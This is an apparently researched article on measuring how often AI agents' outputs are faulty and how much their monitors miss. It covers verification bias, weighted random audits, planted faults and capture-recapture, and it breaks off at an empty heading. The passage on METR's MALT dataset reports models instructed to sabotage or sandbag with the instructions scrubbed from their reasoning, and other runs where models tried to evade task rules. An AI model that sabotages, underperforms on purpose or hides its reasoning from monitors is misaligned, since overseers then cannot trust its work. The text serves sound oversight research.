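If a reviewer catches half the faults and raises no false alarms, a measured error rate of 1.5% is corrected to 0.015 ÷ 0.5 = 3%. The correction also doubles the margin of error, so this reviewer needs about twice as many reviews as a perfect one to reach the same precision. The correction becomes unusable when the reviewer does little better than chance. If a reviewer catches 10% of faults and wrongly flags 8% of sound changes, the denominator is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, and an error of half a percentage point in the measured rate becomes 25 points in the corrected one.

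The hardest part is usually estimating the catch rate and specificity, which requires a set of outputs whose true status is known from a better method. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimated rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

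Researchers now use the same correction when an AI model acts as the judge, and they meet the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's figures for how often AI systems recommended items that didn't exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labels for estimating the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that flags too many violations. It leaves its main results uncorrected and reports corrected rates only to show how much the judge's errors might matter.

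The catch rate must also apply to the outputs under review. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of faults in routine changes but only 40% in complex ones. In a random sample of 1,000 changes, this reviewer finds about 15 of the 30 faults. If the company measured the catch rate on routine changes alone, it would divide 1.5% by 0.75 and get 2%, well below the true rate of 3%. Even with the right catch rate, the correction recovers only the error rate within the reviewed sample. For the sample of 900 routine and 100 complex changes, it gives 2% because it doesn't adjust for how the changes were selected.

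If a reviewer or monitor reports no faults, the measured rate is zero and the correction formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 separate defects in them. An AI judge had noted many such problems in its comments, but the gate did not use those comments and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

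Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. A company that measures its reviewers' catch rate against verdicts like these will overestimate it if the reviewers tend to miss the same defects as the labelers.

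## Can a monitor's catch rate be learned from the cases it flags?

Reviewers can learn very little about a monitor's catch rate from the flagged changes alone. In the worked example, they would find the same 180 faulty changes among those flagged whether the monitor had caught every fault or only one in ten. The catch rate is 100% if none of the other 9,600 changes are faulty, and 10% if 1,620 of them are.

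An AI code reviewer can miss most defects even when most of its comments are useful. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on changes with known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, made useful comments 78% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the known defects. Programmers who saw only its comments would have had little reason to suspect that it missed so many.

### How medicine found the problem

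Doctors usually follow up a positive screening test with a definitive check, such as a biopsy, but rarely do so after a negative one. A missed disease therefore stays hidden at least until symptoms appear. If researchers judge the test only on patients who had the definitive check, their estimates of its performance will be distorted by what is called verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this bias in 1983 and proposed a method for correcting it, which *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes as the first.

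Prostate cancer screening shows how large the distortion can be. The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and doctors have traditionally treated a level of 4 nanograms per millilitre or more as suspicious. *Prostate-specific antigen testing accuracy in community practice* (Hoffman, Gilliland and colleagues, 2002) followed 41,261 men who took the test in the Albuquerque area, of whom only 2,620 had a biopsy. Among the biopsied men, the test had a catch rate of 86% and a specificity of 33%. But men with a high PSA level were 15 times as likely to have a biopsy as the others, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that this bias affects almost all published studies of the test, including their own.

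A large prevention trial came closer to checking everyone. It recommended a biopsy for every man who was still free of diagnosed cancer after seven years, whatever his PSA level. About 65% of the men analysed in its placebo group had at least one biopsy. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) reports that, at a threshold of 4.1, the test had a catch rate of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%.

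Verification bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The trial admitted only men whose starting PSA level was 3 or lower, which excluded many of the cancers the test finds most easily. Biopsies of apparently healthy men also find cancers that may never cause harm. *Getting It Right* points out that some prostate cancers grow slowly or not at all.

Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that the checked patients with a given test result represent all patients with that result, so researchers can scale up each group separately. In the Albuquerque data, a biopsied man with a normal PSA level stands for about 15 times as many men as one with a high level. Weighting the men accordingly lowers the catch rate from 86% to roughly 29% and raises the specificity from 33% to about 88%, both much closer to the trial's figures.

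This calculation is rough because the assumption is doubtful here. A doctor who orders a biopsy despite a normal PSA level may have felt something unusual during an examination. If so, the men biopsied despite normal levels were more likely to have cancer than other men with normal levels, and the correction makes the test look worse than it is. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about precision, which stays unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive check, but not if other information about the patient also affects that decision.

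### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs

Suppose the company reviews all 400 flagged changes and 100 unflagged ones, and finds one fault among the 100. The 500 reviews together contain 181 faults, of which the monitor flagged 180, so its catch rate seems to be 99%. They also contain 319 sound changes, of which the monitor passed 99, so its specificity appears to be 31%. Pooling the reviews overstates the catch rate and understates the specificity because flagged changes make up 80% of the reviews but only 4% of the agent's work.

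If the company drew the 100 unflagged changes at random, it can correct both figures. Each sampled change represents 96 of the 9,600 unflagged changes, so one fault in the sample implies about 96 missed faults in total. The estimated catch rate is 180 ÷ (180 + 96), or 65%.

| Calculation | Catch rate | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pooling all 500 reviews | 99% | 31% |
| Weighting each unflagged review by 96 | 65% | 98% |
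| True figures | 60% | 98% |

The corrected catch rate is close to the truth partly by luck. An exact 95% interval runs from about 26% to 99%, because the estimate depends on a single fault. The next table shows the possible results of drawing 100 unflagged changes when 120 of the 9,600 are faulty.

| Faults found in the 100 | Chance of this result | Estimated catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 28% | 100% |
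| 1 | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 23% | 48% |
| 3 or more | 13% | 38% or lower |

More than a quarter of the time, the company would find no missed faults and might conclude that its monitor catches everything. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found a published example of this in a study of a self-administered test for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected catch rate of 100%, based on definitive checks of 122 of its 435 participants. A single missed case among those 122 would have lowered the corrected rate to 70%.

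Reviewing more unflagged changes makes the estimate steadier. If the company reviews 800 of them at random and finds 10 faults, each review represents 12 changes, so the estimated number of missed faults is 120. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with an interval of about 45% to 73%. That interval is still wide for 1,200 reviews, but it rules out a monitor that catches nearly everything.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read the full chart of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. Tang and colleagues simulated 162 scenarios, varying how common the condition was, how well the algorithm performed and how many charts the reviewers read. They ran each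 scenario 2,000 times, each time with a new group of 3,000 patients, and knew which patients had the condition.

Pooling the reviewed charts overstated the catch rate by 12.9 percentage points on average. It understated specificity by 38.1 points and accuracy, the share of all patients the algorithm classified correctly, by 21.6 points. The right weights removed almost all of the bias, though the estimated catch rate was still about half a point too high because it is a ratio, and ratios estimated from small samples are slightly biased. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% to 96% of the runs.

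The same team tried the method on real records from Duke University's health system. Reviewers had already read every chart, so the true figures were known. The algorithm caught 63% of breast cancers that returned within three years. The nearly 2,400 patients it did not flag included about 40 missed cases, so a random sample of 125 of their charts would contain only about two. Across 500 such samples, the estimated catch rate averaged 66%, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 45% to 87%. The method is nearly unbiased, but a single audit of this size can be off by 20 points.

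The sample of unflagged outputs has to be random. Suppose customers' complaints lead reviewers to some of the unflagged changes, making a faulty change five times as likely to be reviewed as a sound one. A sample of 800 would then contain about 48 faults instead of 10. If the company still weights each review by 12, it will estimate 571 missed faults and a catch rate of 24%. Tang and colleagues found a milder version of this error when they made missed cases slightly more likely to be reviewed than healthy patients. The estimated catch rate became too low, and fewer of the intervals contained the true value.

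### Planting faults

A company can plant faults itself and count how many the monitor flags. It knows where these faults are, so it doesn't have to search for the missed ones, and it can plant enough to estimate the catch rate precisely. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) used this method to compare ways of checking research claims, planting 553 faults in evidence from research papers. A checker that applies fixed rules detected all of them, while two AI judges detected 62% and 58%. If the faults were independent, the margin of error for each judge would be about four percentage points. But they were all edits to the same two papers, so the results may not carry over to other papers.

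A catch rate measured on planted faults applies only to faults that resemble them. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and real faults in code that describes computer chips. For each of 42 designs, 12 AI models reviewed one version with a real fault, made by an AI code generator, and another with a planted fault, usually something like a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real faults (a 94% catch rate) and 9 of 504 planted ones (98%), so a company that relied on the planted faults would expect about a third as many misses as it would get. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, whereas a code generator's mistake sits inside code that was written to look right.

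The difference can be much larger. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a score that combines precision and catch rate fell from 0.847 overall to 0.066 when the AI code reviewers were tested only on real faults. The planted faults were typically confined to about five lines, followed familiar patterns and came one at a time. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that planting can also leave traces that make a fault easier to spot, such as a sudden change in coding style. Medical researchers call a related problem spectrum bias. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately often include clearer cases than doctors see in practice.

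A test with planted faults must also include correct outputs, since a monitor that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every fault. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the faulty designs but also rejected 59% of the correct ones. A monitor can also flag a faulty output for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. An engineer who investigated an incorrect explanation might find nothing wrong and dismiss the flag.

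Deliberate misbehaviour is harder to plant, because an agent has to act it out. For METR's *MALT* (2025), a dataset for testing monitors, researchers instructed models to sabotage tasks or underperform on purpose, then had another model remove any mention of these instructions from the written reasoning. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs. METR cautions that the staged examples are often obvious and that agents might be able to misbehave more subtly, so it doesn't consider a good score sufficient evidence that a monitor would detect real risks.

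The dataset also contains misbehaviour that nobody asked for, including 103 runs in which a model tried to get around a task's rules. METR found such runs by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords and using automated classification, and people then reviewed them. These examples are more realistic, but the dataset leaves out any runs that all of these methods missed. If a new monitor tends to miss the same kinds of runs, its catch rate on the dataset will be too high, which is another case of verification bias.

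Planting faults still takes little effort and can reveal that a monitor is broken. The quality gate that passed all 100 of the coffee agent's conversations would have failed such a test immediately. A monitor that misses easy planted faults will probably miss subtle real ones too, but catching the easy faults is much weaker evidence that it will catch the subtle ones.

### Comparing two detectors

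Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed faults from the overlap between two detectors. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose the monitor catches *A* faults, a second detector catches *B*, and *M* faults appear in both sets. If the second detector's finds are typical of all faults, the monitor's catch rate is about *M*/*B*, and the total number of faults is about *A* × *B*/*M*.

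In the worked example, the monitor catches 180 of the 300 faults. Suppose a second detector catches 150. If the two work independently, the monitor also catches 60% of those 150, or 90. The estimated total is then 180 × 150 ÷ 90 = 300, which is correct.

*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) gives independence as the condition for two sources. This condition fails when the same faults are easy for both detectors to catch. Suppose half of the 300 faults are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor catches 90% of the obvious faults and 30% of the subtle ones, while the second detector catches 80% and 20%.

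| Faults | Total | Caught by monitor | Caught by second detector | Caught by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 150 | 135 | 120 | 108 |
| Subtle | 150 | 45 | 30 | 9 |
| All | 300 | 180 | 150 | 117 |

The estimated total is now 180 × 150 ÷ 117, or about 231, which gives the monitor an estimated catch rate of 78%, when the true rate is 60%. Together the detectors have found 213 faults, so the company would conclude that about 18 remain, when there are 87. The error arises only because both detectors do better on obvious faults. Neither copied the other, and their results are independent within each group. If the second detector found nothing that the monitor missed, the monitor's estimated catch rate would be 100%. If the detectors specialise in different kinds of fault, they overlap too little and the estimate is too low.

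*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used capture-recapture with two automatic classifiers to estimate how many of 2,000 prediction markets were of a particular kind. One classifier searched by keyword and flagged 49 markets, the other searched by meaning and flagged 56, and both flagged 30 of the same markets. The estimated total was 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. The paper treats this estimate as a diagnostic check rather than a count, because it will be too low if the two classifiers respond to the same features. The interval doesn't account for that error.

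People's reports can serve as the second detector, but people also tend to notice obvious faults. OpenAI has compared its monitor's flags with employees' reports, and GovAI has criticised that comparison.

A random sample makes a better second detector, because the draw doesn't depend on how obvious a fault is. If reviewers open 1,000 of the 10,000 changes at random, their sample will contain about 30 faults, of which the monitor will have flagged about 18, or 60%. However, the reviewers must also recognise the faults. If they notice 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones, they will report about 15, and the monitor will have flagged nearly 12 of those, so its catch rate will again appear to be 78% rather than 60%.

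## How should outputs be picked for an audit?

Reviews can give a trustworthy error rate for all outputs if the company sets each output's chance of review in advance and lets a random number generator do the picking. Statisticians call this design-based sampling, because the estimate relies on how the company drew the sample and needs no assumption about where the faults are. The procedure has five steps:

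1. List all outputs from the period, including failed and abandoned ones.
2. Fix each output's inclusion probability, which must be above zero.
3. Draw the sample with a random number generator.
4. Review every output in the sample.
5. Weight each verdict by one divided by the output's inclusion probability.

If agents work around the clock, the list of outputs is never finished. The company can instead give each output a random number between 0 and 1 as it arrives, and review the output if the number is below that output's inclusion probability.

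An audit should include failed outputs, even though there may be little to read. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents, describes a human audit of its automatic judges that began with a frozen list of 1,440 outputs. Outputs that scored zero stayed on the list even if the agent had delivered nothing, because a judge's mistake matters most for those outputs.

### Weighting the verdicts

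Suppose the company reviews 900 of its 8,000 routine changes and 100 of its 2,000 complex ones, drawn at random within each type. On average, the reviewers find 9 faults in the routine changes and 11 in the complex ones. Without weights, that is 20 faults in 1,000 reviews, an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 3%. Each routine change had an 11.25% chance of review, so each reviewed one stands for about 8.9 changes. Each complex change had a 5% chance, so each reviewed one stands for 20. The weighted total is 9 × 8.9 + 11 × 20 ≈ 300 faults, or 3% of the 10,000 changes.

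This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. As before, *R* is 1 for a reviewed change and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is 1 for a faulty change and 0 for a sound one. If *π* is a change's inclusion probability and *N* is the number of changes, then

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × sum of (*R* × *Y* ÷ *π*) over all changes.

Over many repeated draws, *R* averages *π* for each change. The estimate therefore averages

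(1/*N*) × sum of (*π* × *Y* ÷ *π*) = (1/*N*) × sum of *Y* = true error rate.

This makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but the estimate from any single draw can be wrong, and far off if some inclusion probabilities are tiny. A faulty change with a 0.1% chance of review counts as 1,000 faults if it is drawn, which would add ten percentage points to the company's estimated error rate.

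The weights also let auditors combine a random sample with outputs they want to read. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes a manual check of an automatic scorer that looks for overlapping text in models' outputs. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had 84 outputs. Reviewers read all 8 that the scorer had matched, the 15 others with the most overlap, and a random 20 of the remaining 61. Those 20 each have a weight of 3.05, and the other 23 each have a weight of 1 because they were certain to be read.

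*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for AI companies. Auditors would have wide discretion over which research to examine, but would pick some at random or by stratified sampling across the organisation so they could track trends.

### Setting the inclusion probabilities

In a simple random sample, every output has the same inclusion probability. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is then

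√((1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of reviews and *p* is the true error rate. With 1,000 reviews of 10,000 changes and a rate of 3%, this comes to 0.51 percentage points. The factor (1 − *n*/*N*) is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the error as fewer changes remain unread, and makes it zero when reviewers have read them all.

A stratified sample divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number at random from each. The squared standard error is then the sum, over the strata, of

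*W*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*²/*n*,

where *W* is the stratum's share of all outputs, *n* and *N* now refer to that stratum, and *S* is the standard deviation of *Y* within it. Stratifying removes one source of chance error, because the sample can no longer contain too many complex changes by luck. It also lets the company decide where to spend its reviews.

Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that, if every review takes the same effort, the best split makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995 for routine changes and √(0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 0.313 for complex ones. The products are 8,000 × 0.0995 = 796 and 2,000 × 0.313 = 626, so 56% of the reviews should go to routine changes and 44% to complex ones.

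| Split of 1,000 reviews | Chance of review, routine | Chance of review, complex | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | 10% | 10% | 0.51 |
| 900 routine, 100 complex | 11.25% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 800 routine, 200 complex | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 560 routine, 440 complex | 7% | 22% | 0.42 |
| 500 routine, 500 complex | 6.25% | 25% | 0.42 |

With Neyman's split, 1,000 reviews give as precise an estimate as about 1,430 chosen by simple random sampling. Complex changes are eleven times as likely to be faulty, but the best design makes them only about three times as likely to be reviewed, because when faults are rare, the ideal chance of review grows roughly with the square root of the risk.

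The company can't calculate this split exactly, because it would need to know the fault rates that the audit is meant to measure. But a rough guess is usually enough. An equal split does almost as well here, and a poor split makes the weighted estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Splitting checks equally among strata can work badly when the strata have very different sizes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped answers to exam questions by how confident the model said it was. With 200 checked answers, an equal split gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because many checks went to confidence levels that the model seldom used. Splitting the checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and Neyman's split reduced it to 2.41. The models were often far too confident, but this caused no bias because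 their confidence was used only to sort the answers into groups.

A company can also review a small random pilot sample first and use it to plan the rest of the audit. When Tang and colleagues tested this on health records, it improved precision if the missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups but made little difference if the risk scores were uninformative. The gain can be small even with perfect knowledge. In a simulation in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), the ideal allocation reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with auditing every agent run with equal probability.

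The company can also use risk-proportional sampling, which gives each output its own probability of being selected based on a risk score, instead of forming groups. This finds more faults for the same number of reviews, but whether that matters more than a precise error rate depends on the purpose of the audit.

### A working system at Pinterest

Pinterest, a platform for sharing images and videos, has used risk-proportional sampling every day for over a year to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to posts violating a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) explains that user reports are not enough, because many people don't report harmful posts and some seek them out. In the paper's data, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

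The chance of drawing a post is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + small constant).

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. Posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new posts can still be drawn. The constant gives every output a minimum chance of being checked, called a random floor. A language model then labels each drawn post, and the calculation weights each label by the inverse of that post's selection probability.

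These samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples of the same size drawn by views alone. In three example policy areas, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day, enough to detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% in weekly prevalence. The company keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% violated a policy. With 10,000 draws, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%.

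Stronger targeting can make the estimate less precise. When the simulation raised the risk scores to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights. Degrading the risk scores did much less harm, widening the interval by up to 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence. Pinterest can therefore replace its risk models without creating a false jump in its figures, whereas a count of posts flagged by those models would change with every update.

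Weighting can't correct the labelling model's mistakes, so people check a random subsample drawn with the same probabilities. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected prevalence, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence.

An AI company could copy the way Pinterest draws its sample more easily than it could match the sample's size. Pinterest can afford to label 100,000 posts a day because a model can judge an image against a written policy reasonably well, whereas a subtle fault in a code change may take an engineer an hour to find.

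### Why no output can have a zero chance

Suppose the company accepts all routine changes unread and reviews every complex one. It finds 220 faults and reports an error rate of 2.2%. Because it read the whole complex stratum, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the company has missed 80 faults that no calculation on the reviewed changes can reveal.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) shows that this can ruin an estimate even if the unread items are nearly all correct. It estimates how many dollars in grants to US universities went to research, using 121,070 short grant descriptions such as "Cancer research" or "General support". Three language models and a rule-based program labelled every description, and people read 651 of them.

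Koomullil replayed different review policies on these 651 descriptions, hiding the human labels and revealing each one only if a policy selected that description for review. Each of 30 repetitions used two thirds of the descriptions to set up the policy and the remaining third, about 218, to test it. One policy accepted high-confidence machine labels without review, aiming for wrong labels to account for less than 10% of the accepted dollars. It then drew a random sample from the rest.

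The policy met its target easily. On average it accepted 201 of the 218 descriptions, and only 2.6% of the accepted dollars had a wrong label. Yet the 95% intervals for the research total contained the true figure at most 8% of the time, and never when the reading budget was 75 descriptions or more. The intervals covered only the uncertainty about the unaccepted descriptions, as if every accepted label were correct. More reading narrowed the intervals, but they were centred on a slightly wrong number.

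A stricter version accepted about a third of the descriptions, and wrong labels affected only 0.2% of the accepted dollars. Still, the share of intervals containing the true figure fell from 93% to 40% as the reading budget rose from 25 to 150. Koomullil suggests auditing a random sample of the accepted labels too, so that their errors enter the estimate.

A selection probability barely above zero causes similar trouble. Another policy selected descriptions for reading with probability proportional to the money at stake and the uncertainty of a machine prediction. When the predictor was overconfident, descriptions it got confidently wrong were almost never selected, and the few that were received huge weights. After 100 readings, the typical error was $2.39 billion, versus $1.31 billion for a draw based on dollars alone. An equal mix of the two methods reduced the error to $1.41 billion.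 Koomullil did not try other proportions, so these results support setting a floor on the selection probability but don't show how low it can be.

### Using an AI judge's scores

An AI judge can score all 10,000 changes, while people can check only a sample of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimated error rate = average judge score over all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge score) over the reviewed sample.

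The second average estimates how far the judge is off, and adding it corrects the first. This version assumes a simple random sample. Kawano and colleagues explain that other designs weight each difference in the second average by one over its inclusion probability. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians described in 1976.

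In the worked example, the monitor can serve as the judge, scoring each flagged change 1 and every other change 0. It flags 4% of all changes. A random sample of 1,000 contains on average 22 flagged changes that are sound and 12 unflagged ones that are faulty. The average of verdict minus score is therefore (12 − 22) ÷ 1,000 = −1%, and the estimate is 4% − 1% = 3%.

A poor judge does not bias the estimate. Over repeated random draws, the correction averages the true error rate minus the judge's average score, so adding it to that score gives the true rate on average. The judge's quality still affects precision, because the standard error depends on how much the differences between verdict and score vary. The table compares different judges, each with 1,000 random reviews.

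| Judge | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3% | 0.51 |
| A coin flip for each change | 3% | 1.58 |
| The monitor's flags, counted as 1 | 3% | 0.55 |
| The monitor's flags, counted as 0.44 | 3% | 0.44 |

Counting each of the monitor's flags as a whole fault makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the reviews alone. Fewer than half of the flagged changes are faulty, so each flag should count for less. The best weight here is 45% − 1.25% ≈ 0.44, the difference in error rate between flagged and unflagged changes. With that weight, the 1,000 reviews give as precise an estimate as about 1,290 reviews would without the flags. In practice, the company would estimate the best weight from the reviewed sample. This refinement is called PPI++ in machine learning and the generalised regression estimator in survey statistics.

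The method fails if the reviewed sample is biased. If the company used its 400 flagged changes as the sample, the average verdict would be 45% and the average score 100%, so the estimate would be 4% + (45% − 100%) = −51%. That is obviously impossible, but a milder bias would give a wrong figure that looks reasonable, as in Kawano and colleagues' experiment with user ratings.

In Koomullil's grant data, eight sets of machine predictions gave estimates of research funding ranging from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with the same human sample, all eight estimates fell between $13.4 billion and $13.8 billion. The best predictions narrowed the interval only slightly, because the language models' votes had already defined the strata. In a simulation that used a simple random sample of descriptions instead, the same predictions reduced the variance by a factor of about seven. A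 company that stratifies on its monitor's flags should likewise expect little extra precision from using those flags again in the formula.

Each agent needs its own correction if the company wants to compare agents, because a judge may do better on one agent's work than on another's. Mozer shows that a single correction pooled across two groups biases the comparison by the difference between the judge's average errors in each group, and that more reviews don't reduce this bias. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest runs. In Ameur and colleagues' own simulation of four agents, correcting every agent with the same pair of judge error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and the largest bias was 24.5 percentage points. Random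 audits of each agent's work kept the bias below 0.3 points.

The judge must not be trained on the same verdicts that are used to correct it. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) points out that the difference estimator is exactly unbiased only for predictions that don't depend on the sample. If a company wants to train its judge on the reviewed changes, it can split them into parts and score each part with a judge trained on the other parts.

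A judge can also agree with people most of the time and still save no human work. Choi and colleagues examined the alternative of measuring a judge's error rates on human-checked answers and then applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model and a judge on a text benchmark needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample, and none did on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly everything.

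### What goes wrong in practice

The company must decide whether to count actions, changes or sessions, and sample that unit. Suppose agents run 90 short sessions of 10 actions each and 10 long sessions of 500. A tenth of the short sessions and half of the long ones contain a fault, so 14% of all sessions are faulty. If the company draws actions at random and reviewers judge the whole session around each one, about 85% of the draws land in the long sessions, and the unweighted fault rate is about 44%. Weighting each verdict by 1 divided by the number of actions in its session would correct this. If reviewers judge each action in isolation instead, they can miss a harmful sequence of individually harmless steps.

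One verdict can also apply to many outputs. In Koomullil's data, the single word "Education" described 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, so a wrong label for it would have mattered more than thousands of other wrong labels. Similarly, if an agent's script makes the same edit in a thousand files, reviewers need to read the edit only once, but the company must decide whether a mistake in it counts as one fault or a thousand.

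Outputs from the same session or project often share faults, which statisticians call clustering. If the company draws 50 sessions and reviews 20 changes from each, it has 1,000 reviews but less information than 1,000 separate draws would give. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of changes per session and *r* is the correlation between verdicts within a session. If *r* is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the 1,000 reviews are worth about 345 independent ones.

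Ignoring clustering leads people to see differences that aren't there. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 code repositories with ten tasks each. When they treated all the tasks as independent, they found at least one false difference in 19% of runs. Treating each repository as a single unit reduced this to 3.5%. A company can also limit clustering when it draws the sample, as the *EvoCowork* audit did by taking at most two outputs per task.

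A random sample can become biased if reviewers skip some of the outputs in it. A simple random sample of 1,000 changes contains about 200 complex ones. If reviewers skip half of those because they are too hard to follow, they find 8 faults in the 800 routine changes and 11 in the 100 remaining complex ones, for a fault rate of 2.1%. If they replace the skipped changes with routine ones, they are back to 900 routine and 100 complex changes, and the unweighted estimate is 2%. Giving more weight to the complex changes they did read helps only if the skipped ones were equally likely to be faulty, and hard-to-follow changes may well be faulty more often.

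The company should therefore record every skipped output and calculate how much the skips could change the error rate. If all 100 skipped changes were sound, the sample's error rate would be 1.9%, and if all were faulty, it would be 11.9%. A smaller sample that reviewers can finish is often better than a large one with gaps. Some gaps can also be prevented. Before review, *EvoCowork* repaired files that had failed to open because of a technical error.

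Reviewers should not know why they received an output. A reviewer may search a change thoroughly if they know it was flagged, but skim one labelled as part of the random sample. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of the faults in flagged changes but only half of those in unflagged ones. They would confirm 162 of the monitor's 180 catches and estimate 60 missed faults instead of 120. The monitor's catch rate would appear to be 162 ÷ 222 = 73%, when it is 60%. To avoid this, the company can mix all the drawn changes in one shuffled queue and hide the flags, scores and strata from reviewers.

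Koomullil took these precautions. Three people read the 651 descriptions independently, without seeing the machine labels or the strata. They still agreed only 77% of the time on whether a grant was for research. Depending on whose verdicts Koomullil used, the estimated total ranged from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion, a spread 2.7 times as wide as the sampling interval. A company that assigns one reviewer to each output could calculate the sampling interval but would miss the variation between reviewers.

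## How many outputs must be checked?

With 1,000 random reviews, the company in the worked example can measure its 3% error rate to within about one percentage point. Many of the faults that worry people most are far rarer, and a sample of that size may not contain any.

If a share *p* of outputs is faulty, a randomly chosen output is sound with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random checks miss every fault is therefore

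(1 − *p*)^*n*.

*SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a query, gives the example of 1,000 draws when 1% of records match. The draws find no match only about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 1 in 10,000 records match, 1,000 draws find no match 90% of the time.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, the company must bring this expression down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* checks. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.) If the reviewer notices only some of the faults, the company must multiply *p* by the reviewer's catch rate. The last column of the table uses 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's paid testers who refused a dangerous command.

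| Share of outputs with a fault | Checks needed, perfect reviewer | Checks needed, reviewer who catches 13.6% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 in 100 | 100 | 730 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.2 million |

A team that read 50 random transcripts a week, about the number of flagged transcripts Anthropic's reviewers read, would need 60 weeks to read 3,000 and 115 years to read 300,000. But the required number hardly depends on how many outputs the agents produce. At a given fault rate, 3,000 random checks are about as likely to find a fault among a hundred million outputs as among one million.

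### What a clean record shows

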